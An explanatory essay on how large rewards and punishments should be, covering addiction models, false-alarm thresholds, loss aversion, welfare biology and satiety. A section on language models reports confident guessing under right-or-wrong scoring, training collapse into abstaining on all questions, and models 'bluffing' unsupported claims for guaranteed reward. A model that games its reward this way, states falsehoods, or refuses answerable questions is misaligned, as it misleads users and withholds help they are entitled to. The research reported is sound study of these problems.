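R is the reward, V is the learner's estimate of its value, and η (eta) is the learning rate. If R is 1, V rises towards 1, the error shrinks to zero and learning stops.

Many neuroscientists think that brief bursts of dopamine signal this error. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, and Redish assumed that learning could not cancel the extra signal, D. The error for a drug is therefore the larger of R − V + D and D, and never falls below D.

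Redish's simulations used R = 1 and D = 0.025. With a learning rate of 0.1, each dose would raise V by at least 0.0025. Once V had reached 1, 400 more doses would take it to at least 2, and it would keep rising for as long as the agent took the drug.

The runaway growth depends heavily on the lower limit. If the drug simply added D to the usual error, V would settle at 1.025, where R − V + D equals zero, and the drug would be worth hardly more than a natural reward of the same size. The growth therefore comes from the assumption that the brain cannot learn to expect the drug's effect on dopamine.

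The simulated agents chose the drug less often when the competing reward was larger, but more often as they gained experience with the drug. They were also less sensitive to the drug's cost than to the cost of natural rewards. Each 0.1 increase in cost reduced choices of natural rewards by about 15% of their cost-free number, and choices of the drug by about 8%. Redish suggested that this could explain why giving people vouchers for staying off cocaine helps, but only to a limited extent.

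Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, reviews later tests of the model, and the early results contradicted it. Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. If every dose adds value, the remaining lever should have become more valuable despite the smaller doses, but the results did not fit this prediction.

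Another test used blocking. Once an animal has learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. In Redish's model a drug always produces an error, so an animal given a drug instead of food should still learn about the tone. Panlilio and colleagues found normal blocking with a drug. Jaffe and colleagues then compared food with nicotine. Most rats showed normal blocking, but those that responded most strongly to nicotine showed it only with food.

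The last result is striking because the same rats learned normally about food. It also limits the model to a minority of animals. Redish accepts that most animals that take drugs do not become addicted, and suggests that a model in which the animal maintains a steady drug level may describe them better. The model does not explain why learning can cancel the error caused by the same drug in one rat but not in another.

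The size of a drug's reward also depends on the test. When each dose requires twice as many lever presses as the one before, rats will press more times for cocaine than for saccharin, a sweetener. But the same rats reliably take saccharin when they can choose between the two. Redish attributes this to the tests engaging different decision systems, probably habit in the first and planning in the second, which value cocaine differently. If so, natural selection has to match the sizes of rewards within each system, and a reward could be oversized in one system but not in the other.

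Other models produce similar behaviour by different means. In *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009), Dezfouli and colleagues added a reward threshold that rises with long-term drug use, so their model allows blocking with cocaine. In *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, the prediction error persists because the learner keeps an outdated representation of its situation, and the drug has no direct effect on dopamine. That could help with a problem raised in *Disordered gambling*, that only drugs can cause addiction in Redish's model, although people also become addicted to gambling.

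*A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states* reports that animals given cocaine or amphetamine learned less from losses but no less from wins, and chose no more or less randomly than before. If the drugs had scaled up all values by the same factor, a softmax chooser should have become less random. An animal that learns too little from losses could overvalue an option without receiving any extra reward from it.

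Redish thought from the start that it was "highly unlikely" that values really grow without limit. In further simulations, he weakened the effect of dopamine by 1% with each dose. All values then stayed finite and the agents behaved much as before. The weakening applied to natural rewards too, so it did not remove the drug's advantage over them.

Gribkova, Catanho and Gillette (2020), in *Simple Aesthetic Sense and Addiction Emerge in Neural Relations of Cost-Benefit Decision*, simulated a sea slug foraging among two kinds of prey and a drug that gave extreme reward but no nutrition. The reward the slug experienced from the drug weakened with repeated use, but its strong learned preference for the drug did not, and it became malnourished while food was still available. When the experimenters took the drug away, the slug ate prey indiscriminately. When they returned the drug without its reward,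 the slug at first went back to taking it. The simulation shows that weakening a reward after an animal has learned to seek it may come too late to weaken the preference, though we can't infer from it how common such extreme rewards are, because the programmers chose the size of the drug's reward.

### How often should a reward win?

Oversized rewards can therefore cause the damage that Rolls's argument predicts, in at least some animals and under some conditions. The right size for a reward depends on how much the next unit of it adds to fitness, compared with the next unit of anything else the animal could pursue.

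Suppose successive hours of feeding add 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 expected offspring, successive hours of drinking add 0.8 and 0.2, and an hour of play adds 0.05. An animal with five hours should feed for three, drink for two and not play, even though play would do it some good. If it gave up its second hour of drinking to play, it would lose 0.15 expected offspring. With seven hours, it should feed for four, drink for two and play for one.

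Rewards do not all have to be in a similar range at any given moment. Some should rarely determine what an animal does, but should clearly outweigh the others when they do. An animal that always gets enough salt, for example, may never need to seek it. Breathing is also on Rolls's list of rewards, and an animal short of air should put it before everything else. The reward for breathing is then far larger than the others, but it does not dominate the animal's behavior for long, because a few breaths are enough.

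Very small rewards can also affect an agent's choices without ever outweighing a larger reward. If two routes lead to the same berries, and shade on one of them adds 0.1 to a reward of 5, an agent that adds rewards together will take the shaded route, even though it might never leave food to look for shade.

A narrower version of Rolls's argument survives these objections. If two rewards compete, and each is sometimes better for fitness, their values have to cross as the animal's condition changes, at about the point where the next unit of one begins to add more fitness than the next unit of the other. Suppose an animal should turn from food to water after three units of food, and each unit lowers food's value by 10%. Starting values of 5 for food and 4 for water would work, and so would 50 and 40. With 50 and 4, the animal would eat another 21 units before it drank. Where choice is partly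 random, the gap between the values also has to be large enough, relative to the randomness, to prevent serious mistakes. An animal that is indifferent between two berries loses little by choosing at random, but one that is nearly out of water would be in danger if it chose food a quarter of the time.

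## How large punishments should be beside rewards

An agent that receives 3 for one action and 1 for another will learn to take the first, and so will an agent that receives 1 and −1. Only the second agent faces a penalty, but the gap is 2 in both cases, and in many tasks only the gap matters. An animal can likewise compare food with water without a fixed zero. A punisher differs from a small reward only when the position of zero affects behaviour.

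### Where zero lies

Suppose a task never ends and a designer adds the same constant, c, to every reward. With a discount factor of γ, every return rises by c/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and c is 1. All the options gain equally, so the best policy stays the same, even if c turns every penalty into a small positive reward.

This no longer holds if the agent can end the task, because the constant does not apply to steps that never happen. Take a task without discounting that offers three courses:

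- a safe route of 8 steps to a reward of 1
- a risky route of 3 steps, with a 10% chance of a penalty of 1 and otherwise a reward of 1, which averages 0.8
- an exit one step away, with a penalty of 1

If every step carries a penalty of s, the returns are 1 − 8s for the safe route, 0.8 − 3s for the risky one and −1 − s for the exit.

| Cost per step | Safe route | Risky route | Exit | Best course |
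|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.74 | −1.02 | Safe route |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −1.2 | Risky route |
| 1 | −7 | −2.2 | −2 | Exit |

The safe and risky routes are equally good when the penalty per step, s, is 0.04 (5s = 0.2), and the risky route and the exit are equally good when s is 0.9 (2s = 1.8). The penalty at the exit is 1 throughout. A designer who adds a small step penalty to stop the agent from dawdling may therefore push it onto the risky route, and a large one will send it straight to the exit, the worst outcome available. If the agent instead receives a bonus for each step and can wander about collecting it, it has no reason to finish.

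Even in an endless task, adding a constant to every reward can affect learning. Suppose a learner considers only immediate rewards, starts with all its estimates at zero, sets each action's estimate to the last reward it received for that action, and always takes the action with the highest estimate. Two actions are worth 1 and 3. If the learner begins with the first, it will never try the second. Subtracting 4 from both rewards makes them penalties, −3 and −1, but leaves the best policy unchanged. The learner's estimate for the first action then falls to −3, below the zero estimate for the second, so it switches to the second and stays there.

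For animals, the behavioural definitions of reward and punishment set the zero point at the absence of the stimulus. A rat will press a lever to stop a shock, but it won't press one to stop a trickle of food, however small. If the rat had to choose between a mild shock and a strong one, it would pick the mild one, just as it would pick a large meal over a small one. An experimenter can therefore tell a punisher from a small reward only if the animal can also choose to receive neither.

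### The price of a false alarm

Once zero is fixed, the size of a punisher should reflect what different mistakes cost. An animal hears a rustle that may be a predator. If it flees from nothing, it loses F. If it stays when there is a predator, it loses M more than it would have lost by fleeing. Let p be the chance of danger. Fleeing then wastes (1 − p) × F on average and staying wastes p × M, so the animal should flee when

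p > F / (F + M)

In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why pain, anxiety, vomiting and other defences so often seem excessive. In his example, running from a lion uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to 10,000. The animal should run whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 100/10,000, or 1%. The formula above gives the same threshold. F is 100, and M is 9,900 because an animal that escapes a real lion still uses 100 calories running.

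Nesse's conclusion that 99% of the animal's flights will be false alarms holds only for noises exactly at the threshold. An animal that mostly runs from noises with a 20% chance of a lion will be wrong only 80% of the time. The threshold depends on the calories at stake, but the number of false alarms also depends on how well the animal can tell a lion from the wind. With sharper senses, it can run less often and be just as safe. The example also assumes that running gives complete protection. If running averted only half of the attacks, it would save an average of 5,000 calories when a lion was there, and the threshold would rise to 2%.

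The costs also change with the animal's condition. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, a model of how animals use the alarms of other species, counts lost feeding among the costs of fleeing and considers the effect of falling energy reserves. For the well-fed winter bird an hour before dusk, F is close to zero, so it should flee at the slightest sign of a hawk. The bird with 9 units of reserves needs the food to last the night. Its F is 4, all of its expected offspring, and its M is zero, because fleeing from a real hawk only delays its death. The threshold is therefore 4/(4 + 0) = 1, and the bird should stay whatever it hears.

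A designer can calculate the penalty from the threshold. Suppose a simulated forager receives 1 for feeding in safety, 0 for leaving and −k for an attack. If the chance of an attack is p, staying is worth (1 − p) − pk on average, so the forager should leave when p exceeds 1/(1 + k). To reproduce Nesse's 1% threshold, k must be 99. If the designer sets k at 9, the forager will stay until the chance of an attack reaches 10%.

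It is usually better to set the penalty too high than too low. When k is 9, the forager's worst mistake is to ignore a 10% chance of a lion. This loses 1,000 calories on average, while running would have used 100, so the mistake wastes 900. When k is 999, its worst mistake is to run from a 0.1% chance, which uses 100 calories to avoid an average loss of 10 and so wastes 90. But faint rustles may be far more common than stronger signs of a lion, and if they are more than ten times as common, the oversized penalty could do more harm in total.

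### Right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know"

A language model faces a similar decision when it may not be able to answer a question, because it can either answer and risk being wrong or abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models state plausible falsehoods partly because developers score them like students in an exam with no penalty for guessing. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with no information about someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so guessing earns more on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

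Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs k points and abstaining earns 0. If q is the model's chance of being right, answering is worth q − k(1 − q) on average. This is more than zero when

q > k / (1 + k)

So the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident if k is 1, 75% if k is 3 and 90% if k is 9. This is the forager's rule again, with answering in place of staying. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. (They give the deduction for a target of 75% as 2, but their formula makes it 3.)

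In this case the penalty is not really needed. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that an error penalty of L is equivalent to giving L/(1 + L) points for abstaining and none for a mistake. If L is 3, the scores for a correct answer, an abstention and a mistake are 1, 0.75 and 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each and multiplying by 4 gives the original scores of 1, 0 and −3. Subtracting the constant makes no difference because every question gets exactly one response, so the model can't avoid a low score by ending the exam early.

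The scoring rule can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer mistakes.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% correct to 61%, a worse result under ordinary scoring, but with a penalty of 1 for each mistake, its average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. xAI's Grok 4 fell from 49% correct to 36%, but its score with the penalty rose from 0.02 to 0.21.

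Telling models the stakes helps only a little. When the questions stated the scoring, the four models abstained more as the stakes rose. Without the remedy, all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by never answering. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found an even weaker response when they warned 11 leading models of penalties as high as 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that developers have to build the penalty into training.

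### What happens when the penalty enters training

Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a small model, each with a different penalty for errors, on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models learned to abstain selectively, on 5–10% of the easier puzzles but 60–95% of the harder ones.

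Larger penalties were less reliable. With a penalty of 10, the model at one point abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, then recovered and abstained on about 10%. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything.

Always abstaining was the wrong response to a penalty of 20. It scores exactly 0, whereas the model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.559 when the team scored it with a penalty of 20. The same kind of model could have learned a better policy, but training did not produce it. The forager, by contrast, stays in its burrow because that is the best response to an oversized penalty.

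On a set of harder mathematics problems, the trade-off was smoother. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised accuracy on attempted problems from 88.6% to 95.8%, but the model abstained on about a third of the problems in the set.

#### Why models give up

A penalty can push a model towards abstaining on everything if its answers lose points on average. *Honesty Is a Race*, by Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), reports on a small model that was right on 70.1% of the grade-school mathematics problems it answered. At that accuracy, answering everything breaks even at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. Above this, a model that does not yet distinguish easy questions from hard ones gains by answering fewer of both. The puzzle results fit this account. The copy trained without a penalty was eventually right about five times as often as it was wrong, which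 puts its break-even penalty near 5. Training went smoothly at penalties up to 5, had problems at 10 and collapsed at 20.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, explain why a model that has almost stopped answering questions may not recover. If a is the model's probability of answering, the simplest form of training multiplies any pressure to change that probability by a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 at a = 0.5 but about 0.001 at a = 0.001, so a model that almost never answers hardly learns from the few answers it gives. Developers often add an "anchor", a penalty for moving away from the original model, partly to prevent such drift, but in the usual version the same factor shrinks the anchor's pull too.

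As the model abstains more often, its average score rises from below zero towards zero, so a developer watching the score would see steady improvement. In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, abstention spread within ten training steps to questions the model could still solve. The mathematical proof covers simplified models, but not an ordinary language model that uses the same parameters to decide whether to answer and to compose the answer. In one run, a larger model eventually started answering again.

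Che and colleagues' remedy removes the penalty from training. The model always answers and reports its confidence, c. Besides a reward for being right, it receives 1 − (1 − c)² if it is right and 1 − c² if it is wrong. This second score is highest on average when the model reports its true chance of being right. A model with a 70% chance of being right averages 0.79 if it reports 0.7, but only 0.75 if it reports 0.9. Users then set a confidence threshold according to how much an error matters to them. They can hide answers below 75% for one purpose and below 90% for another without retraining the model.

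#### How training can erase the size of a penalty

Sometimes the size of a penalty has no effect on learning because the training method rescales the scores. In a common method called GRPO, a model gives several responses to the same question, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. The standard version first divides each response's distance from the average by the spread of scores in the group.

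Suppose a group contains six abstentions, which score 0, and two wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, the average is −0.25, so each wrong answer is 0.75 below it. With a penalty of 9, each is 6.75 below it. But the spread is also nine times as large, so dividing by it gives every wrong answer −1.73 in both cases. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens in every group with only two different scores, and reports that few groups had three. Che and colleagues add that once answers become rare, dividing by the spread makes every penalty act like a penalty of 1. A model that should answer only at 82% confidence or higher then learns to answer at 50%.

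Such groups also favour abstention whatever the size of the penalty, as long as abstaining scores higher than a mistake. *KARL* (2026) reports that training with scores of 1, 0 and −1 could leave a model stuck abstaining before it had explored the answers it could give. When answers were scored only as right or wrong, the model stopped abstaining.

He and colleagues removed the division and trained a single model to follow whatever confidence target a question stated. This meant that a few questions with high targets could outweigh all the others, because the penalty for a wrong answer at a target of 99% is 99. They therefore multiplied all the scores for each question by the same positive number, which was smaller for higher targets. At a target of 90%, a right answer might earn 0.1 and a wrong one lose 0.9, which keeps the ratio at 9 to 1 and leaves the threshold unchanged.

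As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Earlier training methods had produced almost no change. One model can therefore adjust to different penalties, but this one was still overconfident at the 90% target, since its accuracy there was only about 81%.

#### A penalty that suits a beginner

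The right penalty also depends on the learner's skill, which changes during training. In their main experiments, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded models for judging whether a statement follows from given rules. The models could claim that it follows, which earned a guaranteed reward even when it did not, or attempt a checkable demonstration that it does not, which earned a reward only if it was valid. They call the unsupported claim a bluff. Attempting a demonstration is worthwhile when its chance of success multiplied by its reward exceeds the reward for bluffing.

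Slightly below that break-even point, the model makes fewer attempts while the ones it does make improve. If they improve fast enough, attempting becomes worthwhile before the model stops trying. As a control, the experimenters used a "lottery" that rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward as at the start, so improving did not increase the model's reward. Below break-even, every lottery run collapsed into bluffing, while some of the runs with real checking recovered.

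This suggests starting with generous terms and tightening them later. On the harder version of the task, models trained this way stayed honest in at least 67% of cases in all three runs. Models that had the tight terms from the start fell to 4–15%, and none was above 47% after 160 steps. When a model can abstain, the same reasoning supports starting with a small penalty for errors and raising it as the model improves. Even a well-sized penalty may still discourage the wrong behaviour.

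### Do losses weigh more than gains?

Many psychologists and economists think that people overreact to losses. Rolls suggests that this tendency evolved because one aversive event can kill an animal or ruin its reputation, whereas missing a reward usually does less harm.

Researchers measure loss aversion as a ratio, λ (lambda), the weight of a loss divided by the weight of an equal gain. Someone with a λ of 2 will accept an even chance of losing £10 only if the possible win is more than £20. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky estimated λ at 2.25 in 1992. In a 2024 paper, Brown, Imai, Vieider and Camerer analysed 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of about 1.96. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart reanalysed data from experiments on gambles that mixed gains and losses, and estimated λ at only about 1.31.

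The choice of gambles can also affect how much loss aversion an experiment finds. Experimenters often use a range of gains twice as large as the range of losses. Walasek and Stewart reported in 2015 that loss aversion disappeared when the two ranges were equal and reversed when the losses had the wider range. André and de Langhe objected in 2021 that people in different conditions judged different gambles, and that the reversal was absent from the gambles the conditions shared. In reply, Walasek and colleagues maintained that the range affects which gambles people accept, and argued that λ is an unreliable measure of loss aversion. Gal and Rucker had already argued in 2018 that much of the evidence for loss aversion could reflect a preference for leaving things as they are, which looks like loss aversion whenever change involves giving something up.

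On balance, people in these experiments tend to give losses more weight than gains, but no single ratio describes them. It is harder to show that evolution is responsible. In 2006, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos had capuchin monkeys choose between two traders who gave the same amount of apple on average. One trader showed them one piece and sometimes added another, while the other showed them two and sometimes took one away. The monkeys preferred the first trader. An inherited tendency would explain why monkeys and people behave alike, but Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2008 that the traders also differed in how long the monkeys waited for their food, which could account for the preference.

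Rolls's argument works best for large losses. Suppose an animal's expected offspring rise with the logarithm of its reserves, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. If it has 100 units, losing 50 reduces fitness 1.7 times as much as gaining 50 increases it. For a change of 1 unit, the loss has only about 1% more effect than the gain. Fitness of this kind would make an animal cautious about starvation, but it would not produce a λ of 2, where losses count twice as much as gains, for an animal's mouthful of food or a person's £10 bet. A fixed extra weight on all losses might still have evolved as a rule of thumb if ancestors often met losses that looked small but turned out to be dangerous.

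Even as a rule of thumb, a single multiplier for losses would fail for animals in desperate conditions, such as the bird that will die tonight unless it finds food. Natural selection can make a punisher's weight depend on an animal's state, as the hungry fruit flies show, so a fixed multiplier would be a crude substitute.

### How much enjoyment and suffering would evolution produce?

If rewards feel good and punishers feel bad, the position of zero affects the animal's welfare even where it doesn't affect behaviour. In *Towards Welfare Biology*, Ng (1995) used an economic model to ask how much of each feeling evolution would produce.

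1. For every animal that succeeds, in the sense of reproducing, n others fail. The successful animal enjoys E and each of the others suffers S.
2. The gap between success and failure, E + S, is what motivates animals to succeed.
3. Feelings use up resources. Spending x produces f(x) of either enjoyment or suffering, and each extra unit of spending produces less feeling than the one before.
4. Natural selection makes the gap as wide as possible for a given average cost per animal, M.

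Widening the gap with more suffering uses more resources than with more enjoyment, because n animals fail for every one that succeeds. Selection therefore makes the enjoyment of each success more intense than the suffering of each failure. But because there are more failures, total suffering could still exceed total enjoyment, and Ng concluded that it would.

Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found an error in the original model and withdrew that conclusion. Diminishing returns alone do not ensure that suffering exceeds enjoyment. The square of each function relating feeling to resources must also have diminishing returns, according to *Do Wild Animals Suffer More Than They Enjoy Life?*, a summary of the correction by the animal research organisation Faunalytics. If nine animals fail for each one that succeeds, and feeling rises with the cube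 root of the resources used to produce it, total suffering is three times total enjoyment. If feeling rises with the square root, the two are equal. If it rises with the two-thirds power, total suffering is a ninth of total enjoyment.

Groff and Ng illustrate the corrected model with a logarithmic function, f(x) = ln(1 + αx), where α sets how much feeling a given cost buys. Average suffering minus average enjoyment then comes to

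(1 / (n + 1)) × ln[ ((αM + 1)(n + 1) / 2)ⁿ⁻¹ / nⁿ ]

When nine animals fail for each one that succeeds and αM is 1, the successful animal's enjoyment is 2.30 and the other nine suffer 0.95 in total, so there is more enjoyment than suffering. Raising αM to 2 increases the enjoyment to 2.71 and the total suffering to 4.60, which reverses the balance. In this illustration, animals capable of more intense feelings are worse off on average.

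If the number of failures for each success rises from two to nine, average welfare improves slightly when αM is 1 and falls when αM is 2. Welfare can improve despite more frequent failure because selection then makes each failure less painful, which can outweigh the larger number of failures.

Nobody has measured what an animal gives up to produce a unit of enjoyment or suffering, so we can't use the model to establish which predominates in nature. The model also treats a life as a single success or failure, although an animal experiences thousands of meals, chases and injuries whether or not it breeds. Its most useful lesson for calibration is that selection on behaviour acts on the difference in how outcomes feel. An animal that went from misery to mild discomfort when it ate could be as motivated to eat as one that went from indifference to delight.

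### Learning about reward and punishment separately

There is some evidence that brains process rewards and punishments partly separately. Rolls cites an imaging experiment in which activity in the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex rose with the money people won, and activity in the outer part rose with the money they lost. The anterior cingulate cortex has a similar division between pleasant and unpleasant stimuli. If behaviour depended only on the difference between outcomes, a brain would not need this separation, because it could store punishments as negative rewards and learn about both with one system.

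Drugs that affect dopamine can change how well people learn from rewards relative to punishments. In 2004, Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly reported that people with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, learned better from bad outcomes than from good ones when they were off their medication. On medication that raises dopamine, they learned better from good outcomes. Two years later, Pessiglione and colleagues gave healthy volunteers either a drug that boosts dopamine or one that blocks it. Those given the booster learned to win more money than those given the blocker, but the two groups were equally good at avoiding losses.

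One explanation for separate reward and punishment systems is that neurons can't fire at a negative rate. Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so their rate can rise sharply to signal a large gain but has little room to fall, which makes it hard to distinguish a small loss from a disaster. A second system that fires more for worse outcomes would solve this. Theorists call the two systems opponents because each counteracts the other. In 2002 Daw, Kakade and Dayan proposed serotonin as dopamine's opponent, though later recordings found that many serotonin neurons also respond to rewards. The lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain, has a better-established role. Its neurons fire more when a monkey misses an expected reward, and their activity suppresses dopamine neurons. The two systems are therefore separate but closely connected, so the brain can still weigh a punishment against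 a reward when choosing an action.

#### The MaxPain algorithm

In 2017 Elfwing and Seymour proposed a computational reason for keeping reward and punishment separate. Ordinary reinforcement learning values a situation by the best action available there. A possible fall therefore doesn't lower the value of a square at the edge of a cliff, as long as the agent can walk on safely. That is correct for an agent that never slips, but dangerous for one that is still trying actions at random.

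The MaxPain algorithm learns to predict future reward and future punishment separately. It predicts reward assuming that the agent will go on to take the most rewarding actions, and punishment assuming that it will take the most painful ones. The agent weighs the two predictions against each other when it chooses an action.

Suppose a fall carries a punishment of 10, and the agent discounts future punishment by half at each step. The square at the edge has a predicted punishment of 5, and the square behind it has 2.5. Walking along the edge earns a reward of 8, and the slightly longer path one row back earns 7.5. An ordinary learner chooses the edge. If the agent subtracts 0.4 times the predicted punishment, the edge scores 8 − 2 = 6 and the longer path scores 7.5 − 1 = 6.5, so the agent takes the longer path without having to fall from every square along the edge.

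In simulations, including a grid-navigation task, MaxPain learned more safely than the ordinary method, especially early on. But someone has to choose how much weight to give the pain predictions. In the cliff example, a weight of 0.1 would leave the agent at the edge, with a score of 7.5 against 7.25. Worst-case predictions can also greatly overstate the danger to a skilled agent. The algorithm keeps information about danger that an ordinary learner would discard, but it doesn't determine how large a punisher should be.

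#### Fear that fades as danger becomes familiar

More recent work lets the weight change. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong, Lee and Seymour (2025) simulated agents with an ordinary learner and a separate fear system. The fear system learned which places predicted pain and pushed the agent to withdraw from them, regardless of the ordinary learner's output. Strong, constant fear kept the agents safe but made them slow to collect rewards, and sometimes stopped them from finding the best ones. Agents without fear explored efficiently but suffered more pain.

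The agents balanced the two better when fear had more influence while outcomes were uncertain and less once they became predictable. This resembles the generous terms that kept language models from giving up, except that caution is greatest at the beginning instead of least. The approaches differ because a language model can give many wrong answers in training without harming anyone, while a young animal may not survive its first serious mistake.

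Mahajan and colleagues also tested the idea on people, who had to learn when to approach something and when to withdraw from it to avoid pain. A model with flexible fear accounted for both their choices and their reaction times. The task was simple and the pain was mild, so the experiment can't show whether people adjust their fear the same way when a mistake could kill them.

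## Satiety and persistence: how a reward's value changes as it is received

In the food and water example, the agent turned to water only because each unit of food it ate lowered the value of the next. Animals show a similar effect called reward-specific satiety, in which a reward loses value as the animal receives it, while other rewards keep most of theirs. Someone who has eaten all the chicken they want may still enjoy a banana. For foods, researchers usually call this sensory-specific satiety.

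An animal may eat less of a food for reasons other than this kind of satiety. Its stomach may be full, which makes all food less rewarding (general satiety), or its senses may have adapted, so that the food tastes fainter. An animal that keeps responding steadily may still be sated, because habit can keep it working for a food it no longer wants.

### Ruling out other explanations

In *Modulation of Taste Affect by Hunger, Caloric Satiety, and Sensory-Specific Satiety*, Berridge (1991) produced general satiety in rats without letting them taste a meal, by delivering 10 ml of sweetened milk through a tube to the stomach in about 20 seconds. Ten minutes later, Berridge infused half a millilitre of a test solution into the rat's mouth and filmed its face. Rats respond to tastes they like with rhythmic tongue movements and paw licking, and to tastes they dislike with gapes, head shakes and chin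 rubbing. After the milk, the rats made fewer liking reactions to all three sweet solutions tested than on an ordinary day.

*Reward-specific satiety and reward-specific motivation* (Rolls, Zhang and Feng, 2025) cites an experiment in which people smelled a food for about as long as a meal would last, without eating any. The smell became less pleasant but no less intense, whereas sensory adaptation would have made it seem weaker too. Brain imaging shows a similar separation in taste, with activity in the human orbitofrontal cortex following how pleasant a taste is and activity in the insular taste cortex, which sends taste information to the orbitofrontal cortex, following how strong it is.

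Like habits, choices prompted by a cue can outlast a reward's value. Lingawi, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer*, taught rats that one sound predicted grain pellets and another predicted sugar solution, and separately trained them to press a different lever for each food. The rats then ate one or both foods freely for an hour. When a sound came on, they still favoured the lever for the food it predicted, even if they had just eaten their fill of that food.

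In a companion experiment, a sound that predicted one food made hungry rats press harder on a lever for another. This effect disappeared once the rats were full, whether they had eaten the predicted food or one not used in training. General satiety explains that result better than reward-specific satiety does. Earlier experiments of both kinds had given conflicting results. These experiments show why a rat's choice of lever can be a poor measure of what it currently wants.

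### Neurons that lose interest in one juice

Edmund Rolls and colleagues discovered reward-specific satiety while recording from single neurons in the hypothalamus of monkeys, and later found it in the orbitofrontal cortex. Rolls reports that as a monkey drank a 20% glucose solution, one orbitofrontal neuron's response to glucose gradually declined, reaching zero when the monkey no longer found the solution rewarding. The neuron still responded to blackcurrant juice.

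By contrast, neurons earlier in the pathway keep responding to a food after the animal is full. Yaxley, Rolls and Sienkiewicz (1988), in *The responsiveness of neurons in the insular gustatory cortex*, recorded from the insular taste cortex before, during and after feeding monkeys to satiety with glucose or fruit juice. The monkeys lost their appetite, but the neurons' responses did not depend on hunger. Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, which supplies the orbitofrontal cortex with information about objects the animal sees, also keep responding to the sight of a food after satiety.

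A monkey that has drunk its fill of one juice may refuse it whenever another is available, which shows that the juice's value has fallen but not by how much. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, measured the change by offering two monkeys pairs of "bundles" of set amounts of two drinks. Early in one session, a monkey was equally likely to choose 0.6 ml of blackcurrant juice alone or 0.1 ml of blackcurrant with 0.3 ml of grape juice, so the grape juice was worth 0.5 ml of blackcurrant. As the monkey drank more of both, the mixed bundle needed more blackcurrant to remain equally attractive. If it had needed 0.4 ml of blackcurrant, for example, the same amount of grape juice would have been worth only 0.2 ml.

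Over 74,659 choices, most of the other drinks lost value relative to blackcurrant juice. The loss was large for water. At the point of indifference, one monkey went from accepting about 3 ml of water for each millilitre of blackcurrant to requiring more than 6 ml. Peach juice was the exception and held its value better than blackcurrant. General satiety, tiredness or boredom should have affected both drinks in a bundle, so none of them easily explains these shifts. However, the method measures only relative value, so it would not detect a loss common to both drinks.

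The team also recorded from 98 orbitofrontal neurons that signalled the value of the chosen bundle, and 82 of them changed their responses as the monkeys became sated. One neuron's peak response to the largest amount of grape juice fell by 75%, from 15.2 to 3.8 spikes a second, while its peak response to blackcurrant fell by 29%. Some neurons changed in a direction that was hard to reconcile with a fall in value, but the population's overall response closely followed the monkeys' choices.

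People also turn away from the smell of a food they have just eaten. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* describes an experiment in which volunteers chose between pictures that predicted sweet or savoury food odours. After one odour had lost value, the control group switched to the picture for the other. In another group, the researchers had disrupted the orbitofrontal network with magnetic pulses applied through the scalp. These volunteers kept choosing the picture for the odour that had lost value, even though the pulses did not affect how they rated the odours. Satiety can therefore lower a reward's value without changing a person's choice, if the brain fails to use the new value when choosing.

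### Three yogurts and four sandwiches

If satiety is specific to each food, people should eat more when a meal contains several foods. In 1981, the nutrition researcher Barbara Rolls and colleagues gave 36 female students four courses of sandwiches, and the students ate more when the filling changed from course to course than when it stayed the same. *Effect of food variety on intake of a meal* (Embling, Pink and colleagues, 2021) summarises this experiment and later ones.

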